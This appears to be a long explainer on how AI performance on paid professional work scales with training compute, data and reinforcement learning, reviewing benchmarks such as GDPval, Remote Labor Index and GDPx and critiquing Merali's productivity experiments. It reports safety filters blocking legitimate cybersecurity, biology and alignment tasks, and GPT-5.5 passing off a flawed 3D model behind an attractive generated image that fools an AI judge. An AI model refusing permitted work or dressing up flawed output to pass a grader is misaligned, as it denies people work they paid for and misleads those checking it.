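# How AI performance on paid work improves with training compute, data and practice

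## What does it mean for an AI system to practise paid work?

Companies now use large language models, programs that continue a text one small piece at a time, for work they would otherwise pay a person to do, such as drafting contracts, fixing software, building spreadsheets and answering customers. The quality of that work depends on the computation, data and practice used to develop the model. Practice here means repeated attempts at tasks, with feedback that changes the model. Much of the research since 2020 tries to measure how these three factors affect performance, at first in predicting text and more recently in the work itself.

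An economically valuable task is a piece of work that someone pays for, with an output that a client or manager could accept or reject. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a test made up of 1,320 such tasks from 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable.

In a small invented example, an assistant at a furniture supplier has to prepare a quotation for a client who wants 40 desks and 40 chairs. Desks are $220 each and chairs are $95, with a 10% discount on goods when they come to more than $10,000 and a flat $150 charge for delivery. The goods come to $12,600, the discount brings that down to $11,340, and delivery makes it $11,490. The assistant adds the line items, an expiry date and a short covering note, and the manager either sends the quotation to the client or hands it back. If the assistant had also applied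 the discount to the delivery charge, the total would have been $11,475, which is wrong but looks just as plausible.

A task's duration is the time a skilled person needs to do it, however long the machine takes. Patwardhan and colleagues use tasks that average seven hours by this measure, and price each one by multiplying its hours by the median wage of the occupation. If a skilled assistant needs 40 minutes to prepare a quotation and the median wage is $30 an hour, the task is worth $20.

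Work can be accepted at more than one threshold. In an experiment with consultants, analysts and managers, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) paid $15 for work that graders scored at least 2 out of 7, and another $15 if it scored at least 5. The success rate is the share of attempts that meet a stated standard, so the same outputs have two success rates, and either figure means very little unless the standard is given with it.

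### Where the effort goes

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. It learns through small adjustments to its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count roughly six operations per parameter for every token of text. Pretraining text contains plenty of price quotations and price lists, so a pretrained model can produce something that looks like a quotation. The total may still be wrong, because pretraining rewards the model only for predicting likely tokens, and an incorrect figure can be quite likely.

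For a language model, practice means reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm changes it so that highly scored attempts become more likely. Training on a file of finished quotations by good assistants is imitation, which moves the model towards the demonstrated answers, whereas RL moves it towards those of its own attempts that scored well.

Developers and users can also use computation after training. This inference compute lets a model reason for longer before it answers, for instance, or write several drafts and keep one. Both seem to help with paid work. Patwardhan and colleagues got better deliverables from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 models by raising the reasoning effort, and GPT-5 also improved with a combination of better instructions, four drafts and a judging model. None of this is practice, though, because the model's parameters stay the same from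 one job to the next.

### One step of reinforcement learning

To practise, an AI system needs a training environment, which combines a task with a simulated workplace, tools and scoring. For the quotation, the environment would include the client's email, the price list, a spreadsheet program and some way of checking the result.

The step begins with the model writing, say, 16 attempts at a quotation from the same brief. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random according to a set of probabilities. A verifier, which can be a program, another model or a person, then decides whether each attempt succeeded. Suppose the verifier is a script that gives 1 for a total of $11,490 and 0 for anything else, and that four of the 16 attempts get the total right.

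Then comes the update. A common algorithm, which Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, use on mathematics problems, compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

With four successes in 16 attempts, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets +1.7 and each failure −0.6. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the successful attempts slightly more probable and those of the failures slightly less. The updated model starts on the next batch. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses 48 mathematics problems with 16 attempts each, or 768 scored attempts, for each update in its basic set-up.

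Each attempt gets a single score, so when a quotation succeeds, this procedure reinforces its polite opening sentence as much as the line with the correct discount. The effect of such incidental details averages out only over many attempts. A group in which every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, contributes nothing because no score differs from the mean. Practice in this form therefore works on tasks that the model can already do occasionally. A model with a 25% success rate will produce at least one success in 16 tries about 99% of the time, but at a success rate of 1% that falls to about 15%.

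What the verifier checks also matters a great deal. The script above would pass a quotation with the right total even if the covering note was insulting. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the Chinese developer DeepSeek started the RL of its R1 model with fixed rules, such as matching the answer or running the code, and added a model that scores helpfulness only at a later stage. Human experts can judge both the note and the total, but they are slow. Patwardhan and colleagues' graders took more than an hour per comparison, and an update may need hundreds of judgements.

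### Scaling laws, and what the loss leaves out

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates performance to training compute, data or model size. The original ones describe the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts: the average, over all tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues found that it falls as a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other ingredients are not in short supply:

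$$L(C) \propto C^{-0.050}, \qquad L(D) \propto D^{-0.095}, \qquad L(N) \propto N^{-0.076}$$

Here $C$ is compute, $D$ the number of tokens and $N$ the number of parameters. The exponents are small, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by only 0.95, and using ten times the compute reduces it by about 11%. Halving the loss through compute alone would take $2^{20}$ times as much, or roughly a million. But the trend was regular over more than six orders of magnitude, which made it useful for planning.

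Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revised the advice that followed from it. They trained over 400 models and fitted

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $E$ is a floor, the unpredictability of text itself, and the other terms shrink as the model and its data grow. On Kaplan and colleagues' figures, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, so by about 3.2 times each. They blamed the difference largely on a training schedule that the earlier team had not matched to the length of each run. To test the idea they built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as the older Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla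 won on a large range of tests.

The rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers therefore often deliberately train small models on far more tokens than the rule suggests. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, whose exponent can change from one regime to the next.

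A model with a lower loss isn't necessarily better at paid work, because the loss averages over every token. Whether the manager accepts a quotation of a few hundred tokens may depend on about half a dozen digits. A model can lower its loss by getting better at the boilerplate and still get the total wrong. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would carry over to relevant language tasks.

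Later work has found that task performance only sometimes improves predictably as loss falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, or got worse as loss fell. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work in which loss does correspond to capability, even across architectures, provided that the pretraining data stay the same. Differences in data probably explain part of the disagreement, since they can change task results at equal compute. They can't explain all of it, because Lourie and colleagues still found irregular tasks with the data held fixed. Training after pretraining can also change task performance considerably without changing pretraining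 compute, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out. The 46 tasks were established language-model tests, most of them very unlike a seven-hour deliverable.

### Success rates and log-odds

The success rate is a more direct measure, but it can't go above 100%, so points become harder to gain near the top. Log-odds avoid this because they have no upper or lower limit. They are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. A 50% success rate has log-odds of 0, and a 95% rate has log-odds of about 2.9. The table shows the effect of adding 1 to the log-odds from several starting points.

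| Success rate before | Success rate after | Gain in points | Failures per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 | 95 → 87.5 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 50 → 26.9 |
| 80% | 91.6% | 11.6 | 20 → 8.4 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 | 5 → 1.9 |

The same step in log-odds adds 23 percentage points to a success rate of 50%, but only 3 points to one of 95%. If a model's log-odds of success on quotations rose at a steady pace, its success rate would follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The 3-point gain still removes more than 60% of the remaining failures (last column). A manager who has to check every quotation for the occasional bad one may care more about that reduction than about the jump from 50% to 73%.

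### Three shapes of curve

When researchers plot success against training compute, they mostly fit one of three shapes. Under a power law, $R = A - D/C^{B}$ (where $D$ is now just a constant), each tenfold increase in compute closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the ceiling $A$. A straight line in the logarithm of compute adds the same number of points for each tenfold increase, for ever, which can't be right in the end. The S-curve starts from a level $R_0$, climbs and flattens:

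$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, $B$ sets the steepness of the curve, and the ceiling $A$ may be well below 100%.

The choice between them makes little difference within the range of the data. The invented curves below all pass through 45% at the starting compute and 65.5% at ten times that compute.

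| Training compute | Power law, ceiling 100% | Straight line in log compute | S-curve, ceiling 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 45.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 3× | 55.9% | 54.8% | 57.5% |
| 10× | 65.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| 100× | 78.3% | 85.9% | 69.5% |
| 1,000× | 86.4% | 106.4% | 70.0% |

At 3×, the curves are less than three points apart, a gap that ordinary noise would hide. At 100×, one curve implies a fairly dependable assistant and another implies almost no further progress. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found the same problem in real RL runs: the straight line and the S-curve were often nearly indistinguishable over the range of compute used for fitting. So a good fit is weak evidence for a forecast far beyond the data, whatever the curve's shape.

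### Three meanings of "rapid"

People who argue that practice alone brings rapid mastery can mean quite different things by "practice". Mastery here means performing reliably at or above the level of a skilled professional.

Many GPU-hours of practice may take little calendar time. A GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for an hour. Khatri and colleagues' mid-sized runs took 16,000 GPU-hours on 80 chips, or a little over eight days. If the work could be divided perfectly among ten times as many chips, the same run would finish within a day using the same amount of compute.

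Whether practice takes little compute depends on the comparison. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, which is a lot for a university, but Khatri and colleagues put it at only 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. Practice needed so little partly because it started from a model that was already pretrained.

In the everyday sense, learning quickly means needing few attempts, as when a new office assistant learns to write price quotations after a dozen or so. Reinforcement learning (RL) can take far more. Cheng and colleagues trained their models for 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 attempts per problem, for a total of about 1.6 million attempts. An assistant who wrote ten quotations every working day would need more than 600 years to write that many.

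However, a model can make many attempts at the same task. Tan and colleagues held the total amount of training fixed and varied how many times a 7-billion-parameter model went through the same mathematics problems. Up to 25 rounds made almost no difference to the final error, but at 100 the model was clearly overfitting, meaning that it fitted those problems at the expense of new ones. The experiments did not test office work, but if the result held there, a supplier with 2,000 old quotations on file could get 800,000 useful attempts from them by having the model attempt each one 16 times a round for 25 rounds.

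## How is performance on paid work measured, and where does it stand?

Whether a model works at the level of a skilled professional depends a good deal on who sets the tasks and who judges the results. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, compared three tests of digital work. In February 2026 the best scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 held the top score on both APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, so the gap between 30% and 4% must come from the tests and how their developers run them.

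### Comparison with an expert's work

Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within those sectors, they picked the occupations with the highest total pay among those whose tasks are at least 60% digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience then wrote tasks from their own work. In one public task, which is similar to the furniture quotation, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to send a prospective client a quotation in Excel. The request includes the price sheet, but the model has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web.

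An expert in the same occupation compares the model's deliverable with a human professional's, without being told which is which. For the 2025 results, each model attempted each of 220 tasks three times, and three experts judged each attempt. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally gave its own name.

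The headline figure is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties, so a model equal to the expert would score somewhat above 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 71%, with 50% wins and 21% ties. Splitting the ties evenly would lower its score to 60.5%. The comparison also doesn't show whether a client would accept the work, since a model's deliverable can be usable even if it loses to a very good human one, and can need an hour of repairs even if it beats a sloppy one.

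When the benchmark launched in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives 12.4% for OpenAI's older GPT-4o, 34.1% for o3 and 38.8% for GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues described OpenAI's models as improving roughly linearly over time, but progress then sped up. Scores rose 26 points in the roughly 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and another 32 points in the four months to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. By April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%.

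At that level the test may no longer separate strong models well. GPT-5.2 Pro, a version for harder problems, scored 74%, three points above the ordinary GPT-5.2. But the Pro versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both scored slightly below the ordinary ones.

By November 2026 OpenAI was using an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects from fields such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. This difference doesn't measure how often either model matches a professional.

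The same goes for GDPval-AA, a version of the test run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. An AI judge compares models' deliverables with each other, and the results are converted into Elo ratings like those of chess players. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had a rating of 1,846 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 1,735, according to Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5*. On the usual Elo scale, a 111-point lead means the judge would prefer Opus 5.5's work about 65% of the time. The ratings don't measure how either model compares with a human expert.

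### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and the data company Scale AI collected from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Clients had paid an average of $600 for each project. One project required a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features, and another an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. The freelancers reported an average of 29 hours per project, which Brand and Burnham find fairly believable because the hours correlate with the pay. The collection leans heavily towards multimedia because evaluators must be able to judge the results by looking or listening.

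Human evaluators decide whether the work of an agent, a model that uses software tools to complete a job in many steps, is at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent met this standard on six projects, or 2.5%. About eight months later, in mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The evaluators had results for only 218 of Fable 5's 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%.

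Some of the rise may come from longer time limits and better tools. In the first round, the agents had an hour per project and little relevant software. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%, even though it had more software and a much longer time limit than the agents in the first round. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all worked under the newer conditions, so most of the spread in their scores, from 6.3% to 16.1%, probably reflects differences between the models.

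### Work inside a simulated office

For APEX-Agents, the company Mercor had professionals write 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. A typical task takes an expert about two hours. One task is to model the value of payouts to shareholders if a company converts to a real estate investment trust. The agent has a file system that contains the relevant documents along with material on unrelated companies and projects, and it has no web access. An AI judge checks the answer against a rubric, a list of facts that a correct answer should contain. The February 2026 score of 30% is from this test.

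Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase benchmark has 91 tasks from simulated projects that last several weeks. The agent must work from thousands of chat messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data exports. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the individual criteria, but it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. No model scored above 50% on 31 of the tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable documents. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources, which a busy manager could easily overlook too.

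The chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis introduced an even newer benchmark, GDPx, on 2 November 2026 (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). Its 206 tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law and finance, and an agent normally has up to eight hours for each task. Under30CEO, a business site, describes a finance example with a mock deal in which a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The agent has to find the facts of the deal in about 2,000 files.

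Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12% when GDPx launched, and SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* site lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that two newer models had passed them by 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. At launch, every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Each field has equal weight, so Opus 5.5's zeros in law and finance reduced its total to 12% from an average of about 14.7% over the other nine fields.

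Some of the failures are refusals. Several models have safety classifiers, filters that block requests they rate as dangerous, and these sometimes stopped work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended). Without those three fields, GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first. Kan and colleagues think either ranking is defensible. A biologist whose request the filter blocks gets nothing for the money, but the refusal is weak evidence of what the model could have done. Filters can complicate other comparisons too. OpenAI claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work. But Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine of Fable's that used a fallback model, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

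The GDPx tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies, as the Turkish technology site Tamindir notes in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Such firms know their fields, and SemiAnalysis accepted only partners whose tasks passed its quality checks on the first try. But the start-ups presumably benefit when a test shows that current models fail at the kind of work they sell as training data.

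| Test | Origin of tasks | Human time | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts, from their own work | 7 hours | Win or tie against an expert | 47.6% (Sept 2025), 74% (Feb 2026), 84.9% (Apr 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Completed freelance projects | 29 hours | At least as good as the freelancer's work | 2.5% (launch), 16.1% (mid-2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Experts, with revisions to make tasks harder | 2 hours | AI judge with a rubric | 30% (Feb 2026) |
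| AA-Briefcase | Simulated office projects | Several weeks per project | Every criterion met | 3% (June 2026) |
| GDPx | Start-ups that sell training data | Agent's limit: 8 hours | Varies by field; all-or-nothing in law and finance | 12% (2 Nov 2026), 19.3% (26 Nov 2026) |

### Why the scores are so far apart

Longer tasks are not consistently harder. In February 2026, the best models did much better on GDPval's seven-hour tasks than on APEX-Agents' two-hour tasks.

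One reason is that a GDPval request contains the full context, which a worker would otherwise have to find. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models performed worse when given less of it. In the furniture example, suppose a salesperson had promised the client free delivery on a call, and the transcript is somewhere among 2,000 files. The arithmetic is no harder, but an assistant who misses the transcript will quote $11,490 instead of the correct $11,340, and neither the price list nor the client's email will show the mistake.

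Performance also depends on the form of the output. AI models have generally been weaker with images and 3D models than with text, and the Remote Labor Index consists largely of visual work. In a ring design project, Fable 5 did clearly better than earlier models, but the result still looked unprofessional on closer inspection. Even on GDPval, more than half of GPT-5's PDF files had black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues eliminated the black squares by prompting the model to render its files as images and check them. The same prompt cut the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors to 64% and raised the model's win rate by five points. GPT-5 could already inspect its own work without the prompt, but it did so only 15% of the time.

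All-or-nothing grading can give a zero to work that meets most of the criteria. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, a set of finance and law questions, has a median of 16 criteria per finance question. A model that met each of 16 criteria 80% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 16 on less than 3% of questions. Real criteria are rarely independent, but the example shows how a model can pass most of the checks in AA-Briefcase and still complete almost no task in full. Scores on a finance test from the evaluation company Vals AI also fell substantially when only a perfect answer counted, with the best model at 50.88%.

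Which standard is fairer depends on the work. A missing paragraph is easy to add to a memo, but a wrong total makes a whole price quotation unusable. One legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, gives a submission zero on its main measure if it contains a material factual error such as an invented citation, and a law firm would probably judge the work the same way. A test can also require repeated success, which is closer to mastery. On Artificial Analysis's AA-AnalystAgent, a test with real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI.

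The agent's tools also affect its performance. SemiAnalysis ran models in their own developers' agent software where possible, such as Claude Code for Opus 5.5 and Codex for GPT-6 Astra. APEX-Agents gives every model the same 79 tools, many of which wrap well-known Python libraries in an unfamiliar syntax. Brand and Burnham suspect that models would do better if they could use those libraries directly, in which case the 30% figure is too low.

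The choice of tasks also affects scores, probably more than people tend to notice when they quote them. Patwardhan and colleagues wanted tasks that represent each occupation. The review process for APEX-Agents included making tasks harder for models, and Kan and colleagues described tasks that the best models could solve less than 20% of the time. If a test's designers look for tasks that models fail, a low score at launch is partly a result of that selection. GDPx's 12% is useful for ranking models and tracking their progress, but it doesn't estimate the share of chip design or biology that an AI system can do.

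GDPval excludes tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people, and each task is a single request with no chance to ask questions. A model that scores 84.9% on it could therefore still be far from able to do 84.9% of a person's job. Brand and Burnham expect that models with high scores on such tests would change professional work much as coding agents have changed programming, so that people would delegate and check more and do less by hand.

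These percentages don't account for cost. An attempt at a GDPx task cost $51.41 on average with Opus 5.5 and $16.29 with Gemini 4 Carbon. Dividing by their success rates gives roughly $430 and $150 per successful attempt. Someone also has to check which attempts succeeded, and at a 12% success rate, that could easily cost more than the model.

### How far the graders agree

Experts often disagree about the same work. On GDPval, two human graders agreed 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. They probably disagree mainly over close calls, which become rarer as models pull ahead. If there were only two possible verdicts and each grader made independent mistakes at the same rate, 71% agreement would mean that a grader was right about 82% of the time, so even a flawless model would score only about 82%. GPT-5.5 has scored higher, though ties, which count in the model's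 favour, may explain part of this.

Developers would like to replace these slow and expensive graders with AI judges. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. Scale AI's finance and law questions have text answers and detailed rubrics. On these, an AI judge agreed with experts 80.2% of the time and two experts agreed with each other 79.6% of the time, so the judge seems about as good as a second expert for this kind of work.

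The AI judge did much worse on the Remote Labor Index, where it scored GPT-5.5 almost three times as high as human evaluators did, and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times as high. Assessing a 3D model properly requires opening it in the right program and looking at its geometry, and AI judges are bad at operating such programs for the same reasons that AI workers are. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a flawed 3D model with an attractive picture made by an image generator, and a judge that looks only at the picture will pass that work.

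An AI judge can agree with humans on most projects and still make an error of this size. Out of 100 projects by GPT-5.5, human evaluators would accept about six. If an AI judge accepted those six and also 12 of the 94 bad ones, it would agree with the humans on 88 projects but report a success rate of 18% instead of 6%. When success is rare, even a small share of wrongly accepted failures can outnumber the real successes. The actual AI judge did put the models in the right order, so its scores can be good enough to rank models even when they are useless for estimating how much work an agent can take over.

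APEX-Agents also uses an AI judge, but about 90% of the answers are text and the judge checks for a list of fairly objective facts, so any overrating is probably smaller than on the Remote Labor Index.

### Results from real work

A company can also measure performance without a test, by counting how often agents finish jobs that its own staff need done. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI has tried this with its research work. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight hours. The gains in percentage points are almost equal, but in log-odds the longer tasks improved more, by about 1.3 compared with 1.0.

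Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 69% of communication tasks, 43% of research infrastructure tasks, and only 25% of tasks that involved writing software for running trained models.

These tasks have the messy context that GDPval lacks, and nobody selected them for being hard for models. But the figures are OpenAI's own estimates of a product it sells. The mix of tasks may also have changed between March and October, as researchers learned which ones were worth delegating. OpenAI also found that seemingly finished work sometimes contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

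## How much does more training compute improve professional work?

Scores on tests of paid work have risen with almost every new generation of models. A new generation usually brings better data, training methods and tools along with more training compute, so developers can't tell from the scores how much the extra compute alone contributed. Ali Merali, of Yale's economics department, has tried to measure this in two experiments. He randomly assigned professionals one of 13 language models or no model, and compared how long they took and how good their work was.

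Random assignment makes the groups of workers comparable, but the models differ in more than training compute. The larger ones also tended to be newer. The "effect of ten times the compute" in these experiments is therefore the average difference between models whose training compute differs tenfold, including the effects of any other differences between them.

### Translators

The first experiment dates from 2024, and its models are now outdated. Merali recruited 300 professional translators on the freelance sites Freelancer and Fiverr, split evenly between Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. Each translated six short English texts, which ranged from an economics abstract to a passage of fiction, for 1,800 translations in all. They did the first without help, so that Merali could measure their speed, and most did the other five with a model. Three experienced translators graded each translation out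 of 7, and an average of 6 or more earned a bonus.

People took an average of 601 seconds per text without a model and 414 seconds with one. Among people who had a model, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 51 seconds (12.3%) less time per text and grades 0.25 points (0.18 standard deviations) higher. Earnings per minute rose by 16.1%, because people worked faster and earned bonuses more often.

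The 12.3% saving depends somewhat on how one measures time. In another regression, Merali used the logarithm of time, which reduces the influence of very slow attempts, and found a saving of 8.9% for a tenfold increase in training compute.

Slower translators saved a larger share of their time than faster ones, but the gap was probably much smaller than the factor of four in his abstract. He split the group by their time on the first text and reported that each tenfold increase in training compute saved the fast half 4.9% and the slow half 21.1%. But he appears to have divided both savings by the same overall average of about seven minutes. His regression implies that, with a typical model, the fast half took roughly four minutes per text and the slow half ten. As shares of those times, the savings are about 9% and 15%.

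### Consultants, analysts and managers

In the second experiment, published in December 2025, Merali worked with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly from the research platform Prolific. He screened out about 90% of applicants. The models ranged from Meta's Llama 2 to OpenAI's GPT-5. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average. In one, an analyst had to decide which of four checkout pages for a grocery site had performed best. In another, a manager had to choose a steel supplier for a bid on a $50 million transit hub.

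Each year of model progress was associated with an 8% reduction in the time taken to complete a task, or about two minutes for a 25-minute task. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 15%.

The 8% also reflects a comparison between people who had a model and people who didn't. Merali dates each model by the months since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and enters the people without a model, about a third of the data, as month zero. If having any model saves time, the trend will slope downwards even if all 13 models are equally useful. The grades suggest that this matters. On analysis and writing tasks, they rise by almost 0.4 points a year in the regression that includes the people without a model, but they don't rise in the regression that leaves those people out and uses compute instead of dates.

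The study in the paper also differs from the one Merali planned. In May 2025 he registered a trial of sixteen models and five professions, including solicitors and software engineers. He planned for 200 to 250 people to each do a baseline task and then three more tasks. The paper has 13 models, three professions, and about twice as many people, who each did one task. He doesn't explain the differences. The registration number in the paper belongs to the translator trial in *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (Merali, 2024), which he had planned for 336 translators and no other profession.

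Changes like these are common and can have an ordinary cause, such as trouble finding solicitors. The results of the two main tests in the 2025 registration matter more. The first test was of compute's effect on working time, and the estimate was too imprecise to be much use. The second was of whether that effect depends on a worker's ability, but none of the paper's 30 regression tables includes it. The paper therefore doesn't show whether the translators' result about slow and fast workers also holds for office workers.

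### Compute or algorithms?

Merali divides the yearly saving between compute and algorithms with two separate regressions. In the first, the logarithm of working time falls by 0.0069 for each month of model progress, which gives a yearly total of

$$0.0069 \times 12 \approx 0.083$$

or 8.3 points. The second regression covers only people who had a model. There the logarithm of working time falls by 0.0608 for every tenfold increase in training compute, a saving of about 6%. Training compute grew by about 6.1 times a year over the sample, a little less than a full tenfold step, so compute contributes

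$$\log_{10}(6.1) \times 0.0608 \approx 0.048$$

He credits the remaining 3.5 points to algorithmic progress, which he defines to include better architectures, better software and users' growing experience. By this arithmetic, compute accounts for 58% of the gain and algorithms for 42%. He reports those figures in his conclusion, but gives 56% and 44% in his abstract.

The data hardly support either version. The compute coefficient has a standard error of 0.0593, almost as large as the coefficient, and a p-value of about 0.31. This means that if compute made no difference to working time, about three in ten such experiments would still produce an estimate at least this far from zero. The 95% interval for compute's contribution runs from a saving of 14 points a year, well above the whole trend, to a loss of 4 points. With ten times the compute, analysts and managers were about 9% faster and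 consultants about 6% slower, but none of the three estimates is distinguishable from zero.

More participants would narrow the interval but wouldn't fix the flaws in the method. Only the first regression includes people without a model, so some of the "algorithmic" remainder may be the benefit of having a model at all. That remainder also includes gains from inference compute. An error in the opposite direction arises because larger models were often newer and the compute regression doesn't control for release dates. It therefore overstates the effect of compute by including some of the gains from better data and training methods. Merali mentions a regression that combines dates and compute, which would help with this, but his tables don't include one.

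The experiment with translators remains the better evidence on compute. Its estimate of 8.9% has a much smaller standard error relative to its size, and the 6% estimate for office workers is compatible with it. Both experiments compare only 13 models, though, and their standard errors treat every task as separate evidence, even when many people used the same model. A developer considering a training run ten times larger could reasonably expect it to save a worker using the model some time, perhaps 5% to 10%, but these experiments don't show how much of that saving would come from the compute.

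### Tasks that need tools

Merali calls four of the nine office tasks agentic, meaning that they required several steps with outside tools or documents, such as drawing up a Gantt chart (a project timetable) or finding figures in long International Monetary Fund reports. Having a model raised total earnings by only $0.34 a minute on these tasks, compared with $1.58 on the other five. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.043).

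The yearly time saving was also smaller on the agentic tasks, at 4.8% compared with 10.7% on the other tasks. But controlling for participants' backgrounds and experience with AI nearly closes this gap, bringing the savings to about 9.6% and 10.5%. So there is fair evidence that the models helped less with agentic tasks, but very little evidence that progress on them was slower.

The interface probably explains much of the shortfall. Participants could only exchange text with the models in a chat window, and the models had no tools. In one task, a manager had to correct a junior analyst's report on whether Greece was a good place for a textile factory. The correct figures on employment, bad loans and interest rates were in two IMF reports. The manager had to open the reports, find the right passages and copy them into the chat, and a better model can't do much to shorten that work. Current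 agents can open files and edit spreadsheets themselves, so this result is weak evidence about them.

### What happens when people edit the output

For the five analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had experts grade 109 answers that 11 of the models produced on their own. Grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. But people who used the models scored about 4.3 regardless of which model they had.

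| Who did the work | With a weak model | With a strong model |
|---|---|---|
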